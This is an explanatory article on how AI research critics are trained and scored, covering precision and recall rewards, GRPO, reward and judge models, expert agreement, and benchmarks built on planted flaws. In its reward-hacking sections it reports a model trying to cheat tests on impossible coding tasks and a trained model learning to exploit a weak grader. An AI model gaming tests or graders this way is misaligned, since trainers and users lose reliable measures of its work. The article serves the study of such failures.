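# Reward signals and ground truth for training AI systems to critique research

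## What a research critic is and how it is trained

A research critic is an AI model that reads research, such as a paper, proof or proposal, and writes criticisms of it. Any modern chatbot will do this on request. Training one to do it well requires a reward, a number that is higher for better criticism, so someone has to determine which criticisms are good.

In an invented example, a team reports that a tutoring programme raised pupils' mathematics scores. The critic objects that the team chose a bad control group because it consists of pupils whose parents declined the tutoring, and those families may differ from the ones who accepted in ways that affect scores. The trainer must decide whether to reward this objection.

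The credit a critic's remark deserves depends first on whether it is correct. If a critic says a study failed to assign places at random, but the methods section describes a lottery, the remark deserves no credit, however expert it sounds. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes a real dispute of this kind. A research team withdrew its paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, in protest at reviewers who, the team said, had let AI tools write the criticisms. The reviews faulted the paper for leaving out experiments that the team says were in the text.

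A correct remark can still be trivial. If the team's whole claim rests on comparing tutored pupils with this control group, a bad control group leaves that claim unsupported. If the comparison appears only in a side analysis in the appendix, the same remark matters very little.

The trainer also needs to know what the critic missed. Suppose the team also left out of its analysis every pupil who quit the tutoring halfway, and the critic caught the problem with the control group but overlooked the drop-outs. Nobody can tell that from reading the remark about the control group, so the trainer needs some independent knowledge of what is wrong with the paper. This is the ground truth, meaning the facts about which flaws a piece of research has or, since those facts are rarely available in full, the best available record of them.

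Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) name these distinctions in *PaperCritic*. They call one self-contained criticism a review point. They asked seven AI researchers to rate review points and explain their ratings, and found two standards that all seven shared. A review point is *sound* if its premises are correct according to the paper or the knowledge of the field. It is *substantive* if it gives more than a minor reason to doubt one of the paper's main claims or the central evidence behind it. The team collected 23,215 review points, some written by people and some by AI, on 989 ICLR submissions and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label them. It labelled 27% sound and substantive and another 28% sound but not substantive. The remaining 45% rested on premises that the model judged wrong or could not confirm.

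### Putting a number on a review

A critic usually writes a list of review points, so the trainer has to score the list. Say the review of the tutoring paper has ten points, four of them both sound and substantive. Its *precision*, the share of its points that are good ones, is 0.4. Say also that the trainer holds a list of five known good criticisms of the paper, called *reference points*, and that the review covers three of them. Its *recall*, the share of the reference points that it found, is 0.6. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

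$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The ten-point review has an F1 of 0.48. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Suppose a critic makes only the control-group remark, which is on the list. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.2. A plain average would score this one-line review above the ten-point review, 0.6 to 0.5, but F1 scores it well below, 0.33 to 0.48.

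The ten-point review in the example had four good points but matched only three reference points, so one of its good points isn't among the reference points. That point raises precision but not recall. Ryu and colleagues concede that neither human nor AI reviewers can list every valid concern about a paper, so recall measures only coverage of the known flaws.

Existing models tend to have higher recall than precision. On the PaperCritic test papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 covered 73.8% of the reference points, but only 29.3% of what it wrote counted as sound and substantive. The rest was wrong or beside the point.

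### How the number trains the critic

The older way to train a critic is supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate good criticisms that people have collected. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) used this method, mostly to criticize summaries. Reinforcement learning doesn't require example criticisms to imitate. The critic reads a paper and writes several reviews of it, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Each review receives a numerical score. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make reviews like the high-scoring ones more likely and reviews like the low-scoring ones less likely, and moves on to the next paper.

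The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which is used by Ryu and colleagues and in *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026). It compares each review's reward with the average for its group. If four reviews of a paper receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, so training makes the critic more likely to write reviews like the second and fourth and less likely to write reviews like the other two.

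If every review of a paper gets the same reward, the critic learns nothing from that paper, however accurate the reward is. The PaperCritic set-up also gives a single reward for the whole review, so the remark about the control group has no reward of its own. Whether training encourages that remark depends on what else the critic wrote in the same review, and it takes many papers to separate good habits from the bad ones they happened to appear with.

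### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without

For some tasks, the reward is easy to compute. A programmer writes tests, and the model's code passes or fails them. Similarly, the model's solution to a mathematics problem can be checked against a known answer. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, credit this kind of reward with substantial gains in mathematical reasoning, logic puzzles and programming.

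A *fuzzy task* has no clear test of success, and people's own judgement of the result is unreliable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" to distinguish them from tasks like spotting a bus in a photograph, which everybody gets right even though nobody can write down the rule. They count deciding what a research paper implies as a fuzzy task. They cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through, as evidence that experts can be wrong together.

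Criticising research involves both factual checks and judgement. Anyone can confirm with a search that a cited paper doesn't exist, but competent people will differ on whether a control group is bad enough to throw out the conclusion. The program chairs of ICLR describe the correctness of a paper as "mostly objective" but add that checking it can take a huge amount of work.

One fallback is to train the critic on experts' grades of its reviews. Bowkis and colleagues object that on such tasks human approval does not show that an output is correct. A critic trained on approval learns to write what experts approve of, including what they approve of by mistake. Physicists did eventually abandon the aether because of experiments and a better theory, but that took decades, and a training run needs a reward right away.

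### Reward models, judges and reward hacking

Experts are also too slow to score as many outputs as training can require. When Ye and Benton trained models directly on an expert's scores, they needed on the order of 100,000 scored outputs to get the best results, so they used a large AI model as the "expert". Trainers therefore use a *reward model*, a model whose scores serve as the reward. In PaperCritic, for instance, a small language model trained to copy GPT-5.4's labels classifies each review point as sound or unsound.

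*Judge* is the broader term, covering any model or person that scores a critique, in training or in a test. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a study that used both kinds. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with reviews by Claude Opus. GPT-5.5, as judge, chose the AI review every time. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. These preferences don't show how many of the flaws listed in the preferred reviews were real.

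The critic will adapt to whatever produces its score. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing better at the task the reward stands for. It happens even where there is an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks.

With a reward model the problem is worse, because the scorer can be wrong. Ye and Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to plan the first experiment of a research project in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. A second copy of Haiku supplied the reward, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 scored the plans separately, in place of a human expert. Opus's scores rose at first but were falling within a few hundred training steps, although the model was still being trained on its copy's reward. Even at their peak, Opus's scores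 had risen by only 39% of the gain that training directly on them could achieve. In a parallel experiment with short stories and a different small model, the figure was 8%.

Before training began, the weak grader's scores agreed fairly well with the expert's. This is worrying because a grader can be good enough to rank an untrained model's work and still become unreliable once a few hundred training steps have taught the model to produce what the grader overrates.

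Critics do this too, and a partial reward is enough to cause it. Ryu and colleagues retrained PaperCritic without the recall half of its reward. Precision, the only thing still rewarded, rose from 47.4% to 65.0%, but recall fell from 51.4% to 10.3%. The critic's comments were now more reliable, and it missed about nine in ten of the known flaws, much like the one-line review of the tutoring paper.

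### Why people want research critics

One reason to build research critics is the growing number of papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv, the server on which researchers post papers ahead of formal publication, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled to 40,363 in September 2026. Conferences are also receiving more papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people to handle them.

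Tripling the committee works only while there are qualified people left to recruit, and ICLR's chairs doubt that there are. They write that in a field with many more newcomers than experts, there may not be enough people to review all the work that others want to publish. They have capped submissions for 2027 at 20 papers per author, and at one for newcomers. They also complain that AI systems now produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot check any of the main claims.

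Some reviewers now use AI even when the rules forbid it. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, the organisers barred some reviewers from using language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of that group admitted in a later survey to having used one.

Authors also want critics, preferably before reviewers see the paper. Google has offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors at several conferences. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at ICML in which 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. These are self-reports, and only from authors who replied, but authors who spent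 that long fixing a gap are probably right that it existed.

Some research is done by AI itself. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that goes from idea through experiments to a finished paper. Bowkis and colleagues worry about using such AI agents to do the research that people rely on to judge whether the next AI is safe. They expect the mistakes in that research to concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. A critic that found real flaws in such work would be very useful, but it could do real harm if its criticisms only sounded right.

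A critic can also provide the reward for training an AI author. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers several systems, including CycleResearcher, in which one model writes manuscripts and learns from the scores a second model gives them. The second model is trained to imitate human reviewers' scores.

### Verdicts and criticisms

CycleResearcher's writer learns from a score. A score is a verdict, either a mark out of ten or an accept-or-reject decision, and criticisms are the reasons behind it. The AI Scientist includes an Automated Reviewer that predicts conference acceptance decisions about as well as human reviewers do. Its developers used the reviewer to compare versions of their system, and a verdict may be enough for that, but it doesn't identify what to fix in a rejected paper.

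A reward for matching the human reviewers' verdict also doesn't show whether the critic found a real problem. Suppose a lottery did decide the places in the tutoring paper, so that the control group is fine and the real problem is the missing drop-outs. One critic recommends rejection because of the control group, and another because of the drop-outs. If the human reviewers also rejected the paper, both critics get the same reward, even though the first critic's only objection was wrong.

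Conferences produce tens of thousands of verdicts a year, already in numerical form, which makes them a convenient training signal. But a critic can match many of them without reading the papers. NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, accepted 24.5% of its submissions, so a critic that rejected every paper and gave no reasons would have agreed with the final decision about three times in four.

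## How far experts agree on what counts as a flaw

When two expert committees independently judged the same NeurIPS submissions, they made the same decision on roughly three papers in four. A critic that rejected everything would match either committee about as often. NeurIPS ran this experiment in 2014 and again in 2021, each time with roughly 10% of its submissions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that, of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. Across all papers in the experiment, the committees disagreed on about 26% in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

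Most of the agreement between the two committees is about rejections, which are easy to agree on when committees reject most papers. The figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers it reviewed. If both had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three-quarters of the papers the other accepted. The actual share was about half, which is clearly better than chance, but a critic trained to reproduce these decisions would be learning from verdicts that partly depend on which committee a paper happened to get.

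Still, two committees could agree on every flaw in a paper but disagree on whether the flaws are bad enough to reject it. Researchers have to ask experts about each criticism separately to find out whether they agree on the flaws themselves.

### Rating criticisms one at a time

Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, to rate 2,960 review points on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist rated papers from their own subfield, and the rating took 469 hours in total. All 82 papers had public reviews and a public pre-review manuscript, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers.

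The AI review points came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. Each model could open the manuscript, supplementary files and any submitted code, and search the web except for the publishers' sites. Each could make at most five points per paper.

The scientists answered up to three questions about each point. They first decided whether it was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer stated it clearly. If it was correct, they graded it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

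The scientists also picked the best and the worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages over papers. Its last column shows the share of points that were correct, fully significant and well evidenced.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
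| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more important. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer on the combined measure (p = 0.009), and the other two models' scores did not differ significantly from that reviewer's.

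The five-point limit probably helped the models, because a reviewer who can make only five points will tend to leave out typos. The human reviewers had no such limit and averaged nearly nine points. Kim and colleagues, however, regard the limit as a stricter standard for AI. The prompt also told the models to attach quotations to every point, so their high marks for evidence are not surprising.

The scientists' written comments help explain what was wrong with the AI reviewers' points. Of 260 complaints, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the point irrelevant, because CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps them internally and nobody expects authors to publish them. Another 37 were about AI reviewers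 calling something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality study didn't account for a known bias in its pollution data, and the expert cited the line numbers where the paper corrected for it.

Anyone can settle the air-quality dispute by checking the right page. The CERN dispute is harder to settle, because an outsider might reasonably think that particle physicists *should* publish those details and that the norm of leaving them out is the flaw.

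### How little reviewers overlap

Two reviewers of the same paper mostly write about different things. Kim and colleagues paired every point in one review with every point in another review of the same paper, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two points made the same criticism of the same part. The model's judgments matched human labels on 92.7% of 164 pairs, and Kim and colleagues corrected their estimates for its known error rates. The points made the same criticism in about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers and about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers.

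Part of that gap comes from the length of the lists. The AI reviews averaged about four points and the human ones about nine, and shorter lists can reach a higher overlap. Two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match in only 9 of 81, or 11%. The models' 21% is close to the maximum for lists of four, while the human reviewers' 3% is under a third of the maximum for lists of nine. After allowing for length, the models still overlap more than people do, but by less than a factor of seven. Agreement among several AI models is weaker confirmation of a flaw than the same agreement among people.

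A second human reviewer made 25.8% of the first human's points, and a single AI reviewer made 27.1%. If a trainer uses one human review as the list of reference points, a competent human colleague would therefore score a recall of about 0.26. Another reviewer is more likely to make the same point if it is a good one. Of the human points that were good on all three questions, one AI reviewer found 36.3% and the three models together found 59.2%. A trainer who keeps only the best human points therefore gets a fairer list.

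About 26% of the AI points matched no human reviewer's point. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the matched AI points, a difference that could be chance. The unmatched points were somewhat less important, with 48.1% good on all three questions, compared with 54.8% of the matched points. A reward that counted every unmatched point as an error would be wrong about four times in five.

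### Two coefficients for one set of ratings

All of these results depend on the scientists' ratings, so it matters whether a second scientist would have given the same ones. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated every point, which gave two ratings for each of 908 points.

| Question | Points | Same answer | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
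| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kappa and AC1 both measure how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. On correctness, kappa is conventionally "fair" and AC1 "almost perfect", for the same ratings of the same points. Both have the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

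where $p_o$ is the observed agreement, here 0.858, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ only in $p_e$. If rater A calls a share $q_A$ of the points correct and rater B a share $q_B$, and $q$ is the average of the two, then for a yes-or-no question

$$p_e^{\kappa} = q_A q_B + (1-q_A)(1-q_B), \qquad p_e^{AC1} = 2q(1-q)$$

Cohen's chance term is the agreement expected from two raters who ignore the point in front of them and say "correct" as often as the real raters do. If nearly everything is rated correct, such raters agree nearly all the time, so kappa counts little of the real raters' agreement as better than chance. Gwet's chance term, by contrast, is largest, at 0.5, when the answers are evenly split, and shrinks towards zero as one answer becomes more dominant.

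The share of points rated correct can be worked out from the table. Only correct points went on to the significance question, so the 743 points there should be the ones that both raters called correct. Agreement on 85.8% of 908 points is 779 points. That leaves 36 that both called incorrect and 129 on which they split. Averaged over the two raters, the share called correct is about 89%. Taking $q_A = q_B = 0.89$ for simplicity, the formulas give

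$$p_e^{\kappa} = 0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.80, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.858-0.803}{1-0.803} \approx 0.28$$

$$p_e^{AC1} = 2 \times 0.89 \times 0.11 \approx 0.20, \qquad AC1 \approx \frac{0.858-0.197}{1-0.197} \approx 0.82$$

(The second fraction in each line uses the unrounded share.) Both published coefficients come out, so neither is a mistake.

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa is known to be misleadingly low when one answer dominates. That is reasonable for describing the ratings as a whole, but a trainer needs to identify the wrong points so that the critic stops making them, and for that purpose the low kappa is a fair warning. The other rater agreed with only 72 of the 201 "incorrect" ratings on these points (36%), but with 92% of the "correct" ratings. An expert's acceptance of a criticism is therefore fairly dependable, but when one expert rejects a criticism, another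 will more often than not accept it. Some of these disagreements may be about whether the reviewer stated the point clearly, because raters judged clarity as part of the same question.

A trainer could penalise only the points that both experts reject, but those are 36 of 908, and each had to be rated twice. A scientist needed a little over four hours to rate one paper's reviews, so there won't be many such labels.

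A judge can also reach high raw agreement without being able to tell correct points from wrong ones. A judge that called every point correct would match a given expert on about 89% of these points, more often than the experts matched each other. Kim and colleagues tested AI models as replacements for the scientists, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.9% agreement on correctness, slightly above the human figure of 85.8%. That result alone can't show that the model recognises wrong criticisms.

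The raters often disagreed about significance. They chose the same grade out of three 59.9% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. With the first two questions combined, the two scientists gave identical answers on only about 53% of the 908 points. If the critic's reward depends on one expert's view of what matters, a second expert would often have rewarded something else. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because GRPO only compares reviews of the same paper, and a rater who is equally harsh on all of them doesn't change which one scores highest. Disagreement about which problem is the serious one does change the ranking. Using more papers will average out that effect only if the raters' preferences differ at random, and if the raters all come from one school of thought, the critic will learn that school's preferences.

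Raters agreed well on evidence mainly because almost everything passed. A reward for evidence would be nearly the same for every review, so the critic would learn little from it.

### An AI judge in place of the scientists

Kim and colleagues used their ratings to build PeerReview Bench, a 78-paper test in which an AI judge rates the points in place of the scientists. A point is good if it passes all three questions, and the good human points serve as the reference. With a limit of five points per paper, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best F1, about 51%, with a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 38.4%.

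On the PaperCritic test papers, precision was lower than recall. The five-point limit explains some of the reversal, because a short list is easier to keep free of invalid criticisms but covers fewer flaws. But the two benchmarks also apply different standards to different papers, so their precision scores can't be compared.

The AI judge also appears to be much more lenient than the scientists. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's points good on all three questions, while on PeerReview Bench the same model has a precision of 88.9%. The figures are 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The three models stay in the same order, so the judge may be adequate for ranking them. In training, though, it would reward many points that a scientist would have rejected, and it seems to favour some models' points more than others'.

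### Wrong opinions in human reviews

Most trainers can't afford 469 hours of expert time, so they take their reference points from published conference reviews. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many of those reviews contain mistakes. Their evidence was the arguments made during the review of 3,900 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS.

A language model split the reviews into single opinions and grouped those about the same topic. It then looked for conflicts between two reviewers, or between a reviewer and the authors, who can reply to their reviews. For each conflict, it used the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer summarizes the reasons for the final decision, to mark one side as incorrect.

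Conflicts between reviewers exposed an incorrect opinion in 7.6% of reviews and 22.1% of papers, compared with 36.8% of reviews and 75.7% of papers for conflicts between reviewers and authors. The difference makes sense because two reviewers seldom make the same point and so rarely have the chance to contradict each other, whereas authors try to answer everything. Most disputes with authors arose because a reviewer misunderstood the paper or missed a detail.

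These figures are less alarming than they look, because a review in this collection contains between nine and ten opinions on average, and a review with one bad opinion can still be mostly right. This is consistent with the results for the *Nature*-family papers, where even the lowest-rated human reviewers were correct 79.1% of the time.

The labels are rough. Deng and colleagues call the meta-review a coarse signal, and it needn't settle every dispute, so the language model must sometimes have guessed which side the meta-reviewer favoured. Authors also have a motive to call a damaging criticism wrong, and a mistaken opinion that nobody objected to stays in the collection as correct. Deng and colleagues argue that using the humans' own disputes is still more reliable than asking a language model which criticisms are right. That seems plausible for catching misreadings, since authors know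 what is in their paper, but they are among the worst judges of how much its weaknesses matter.

Deng and colleagues also measured how much human reviews leave out. They sorted opinions into 23 categories, such as the originality of the method or the quality of the experiments. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.1 categories, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. CoCoReviewBench therefore scores a critic only in the categories that the human reviewers commented on. A critic doesn't lose marks for raising a subject they all left out, but a valid new point in a category they did cover can still go unrewarded.

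### When the dispute is over what a flaw is

*Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, published anonymously in late October 2026, is an AI audit of 138 papers by the two economists, who are known for their estimates of inequality and their case for taxing the rich. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper independently. They recomputed the main numbers from the authors' files where they could and checked what the cited sources say. A third AI agent then tried to refute each reported problem and graded the 2,035 that survived, rating 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number.

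The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised the audit in a blog post of the same title and called for "a radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments that draw on it. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who has used AI tools to replicate research, reports that the auditor divided the 147 serious problems into 53 "major defects" and 94 "major contested choices". The auditor also conceded that the main results generally hold in direction, even where they do not hold in size.

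Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a tax on billionaires. According to *Proposición 40*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, he also replied that many of the supposed errors are choices of method, that other economists had debated the papers, and that later work had improved on them. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used AI to check the audit and found it biased, according to the same column.

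Some of the findings are easy to check. A 2026 paper by Ben Tippet and Zucman proposes that British households worth over £100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, including the income tax they already pay. The less they pay now, the more the new tax raises. The paper assumes they now pay 0.2% of their wealth, but the auditor objects that the study the paper cites assumes 1.2% for households worth between £100 million and £1 billion. Using the cited figures lowers the estimated revenue from £10.41 billion to £8.01 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026). Anyone can look up the cited study's assumption, but Tippet and Zucman might have a good reason for departing from it. The auditor found no reply from them on this calculation.

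Other findings can't be settled by looking up a fact. Saez and Zucman count all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. Under the agencies' rule, the tax rate of the top 1% has fallen by 8 to 10 percentage points since 1950 instead of 13. The auditor is right that the choice affects the result, but whether it is a flaw depends on who bears the corporate tax, which economists have argued about for decades.

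The auditor's best evidence that these choices are more than careless slips is their direction. Of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction, 703 made the paper's claim look stronger than it should and only 19 made it look weaker. Careless slips ought to go both ways. But the AI agents graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim, and a search on that basis will mostly find problems that made the claim look too strong. The imbalance could therefore come from the papers or from the audit.

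Running the same audit on other economists' papers would help to separate the two. The nearest comparison is in the Hindustan Times article *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* The Economist and Refine, a research-verification firm, checked 100 randomly chosen papers accepted by the top five economics journals. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but found grave errors in only one paper in ten. The auditor of Saez and Zucman flagged only 15 issues per paper but counted more than one serious problem per paper. Either Saez and Zucman's papers are much worse than the average top-journal paper, or the threshold for a serious error differed greatly between the two checks. Outsiders can't tell which, partly because, as Pielke complains, Saez and Zucman's auditor published neither code nor data.

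A trainer who wanted to use this audit as ground truth would have to decide whether contested choices count as flaws. A critic that reported exactly these 147 problems would have a precision of 1 if they do, but only 0.36 if just the defects count.

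## Planted flaws as ground truth

The dispute over Saez and Zucman's papers is hard to settle because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with them. A trainer can avoid this problem by planting an error in a piece of research, because the trainer then knows what the error is, where it is and which claim it breaks.

In one version of the tutoring study, a lottery decided which pupils got a place, so the comparison with the other pupils is fair. The trainer edits the methods section to say that parents decided instead, and changes any later sentence that mentions the lottery. The conclusion that tutoring raised the scores then no longer follows. The trainer keeps the original wording, the new wording and a note on why the change matters. The critic reads only the altered paper and earns a reward if one of its review points matches the note.

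Because the flaw is planted, no panel has to agree that it exists, and it can be one that reviewers usually miss. Dudík cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews caught an inserted flaw. A critic trained to imitate those reviews would have learned to overlook it.

### Bugs planted in code

OpenAI first tried the method on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had just caught it in a code review. The team also asked them to run a critic model and check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The rule would also suit GRPO, in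 which a model learns nothing from a flaw that all its attempts catch.

CriticGPT was rewarded for catching the bug only indirectly, through human ratings. The contractor who had planted the bug compared three model-written critiques with their own description of it and rated all four. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and CriticGPT trained on its scores. The planted bug mainly helped the contractors, who could see at once which critiques had found it. When McAleese and colleagues used only ratings of critiques of unmodified code, the resulting critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect the reward model was the cause, because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to go by.

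On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one more than 80% of the time. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, the preference fell to 63%. Part of that drop is probably a selection effect, since a person had already caught every natural bug in the test, which favors human critics.

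The critics also invented bugs, and those that invented more caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance after training. They had CriticGPT produce 28 candidate critiques of a piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique objects to, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the team chose. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which miss less and invent more. The four weights they tried gave between two and five objections on average, and they say they don't know which balance is best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

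### Errors that break a paper's claims

The first flaws planted in research papers were made by hand, in far too few papers to train on. Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of the errors, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to plant errors for *FLAWS*, starting with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025. A model read each paper, listed its main falsifiable claims and rewrote one or more passages to undermine each claim, with an explanation of the error. A fresh copy of the same model discarded errors that were invalid or too easy. Another copy was then told that one claim in the altered paper had been undermined and tried to locate the error. If it succeeded, the team discarded that error too.

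These filters removed nearly all the errors. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 and rejected most of them as too easy. It then found, by itself, about half of those the team could insert cleanly. 468 were left after the last step, turning the altered papers into PDFs. The finished test has 713 errors, one per altered paper, with 265 from GPT-5 and 448 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A tested model returns up to ten excerpts that it thinks contain an error, with the most serious first. To see whether an excerpt $y$ matches the altered passage $x$, Xi and colleagues count the words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If that number is $d$, the similarity is

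$$S = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths in words. If two 20-word passages differ by eight words, $S$ is 0.6. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match, and so does an excerpt that a language model judges to be the right one. (The full version also compares runs of sentences within each passage, so that a critic can quote part of it.) The method gave the same answer as human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases on which the annotators agreed.

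The table shows how often each model's first one, three or ten excerpts included the planted error. All five models date from 2025.

| Model | Excerpts returned (median) | First 1 | First 3 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 9 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 4 to 5 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
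| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These scores are low partly by design, because the team had removed every error that its own author could find. The ranking also depends on how many excerpts each model returned. DeepSeek and Gemini score almost the same after three excerpts, and DeepSeek's large lead after ten comes mostly from returning twice as many excerpts as Gemini.

A reward based on matching excerpts would also credit a critic that pointed to the right passage but missed the flaw. For example, the critic could quote the altered sentence about the parents and complain only that it is badly written.

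### Two designs side by side

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses short experiment proposals instead of whole papers. A language model reconstructs a proposal of about 1,000 words from an experiment in a prominent machine-learning paper, then writes a second version with one methodological flaw, typically changing 2% of the text. The flaw might be giving one method more tuning than its rival, or letting test data leak into training. The tested model sees both versions and is asked to pick the sounder one.

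Each of the 1,858 pairs appears twice, once in each order, and a model gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and many models did far worse because their answers depended on the order. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the original in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

In practice, critics rarely have a version of the proposal without the flaw to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each proposal alone from 0 to 100, Opus 5 scored the original higher than the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Every model did worse when scoring proposals alone than when it saw both versions.

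The models' written reasoning explains some of the failures. It often mentioned the altered detail but treated it as acceptable. One model preferred a design whose image captions leaked information to the method under test, because the proposal disclosed the leak. Others judged a flawed choice sound because it was common practice.

Ebadian and colleagues also checked for lucky guesses. For cases in which a model had picked the original in only one of the two orders, they had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the model's reasoning in that order with the recorded flaw. In 85.5% of these cases, the model had identified the planted flaw for the right reason. In nearly all the rest, it had objected to the right detail for a different reason. A reward based only on location would credit those cases too, so a trainer should check the critic's explanation against the recorded flaw as well as checking which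 passage it identified.

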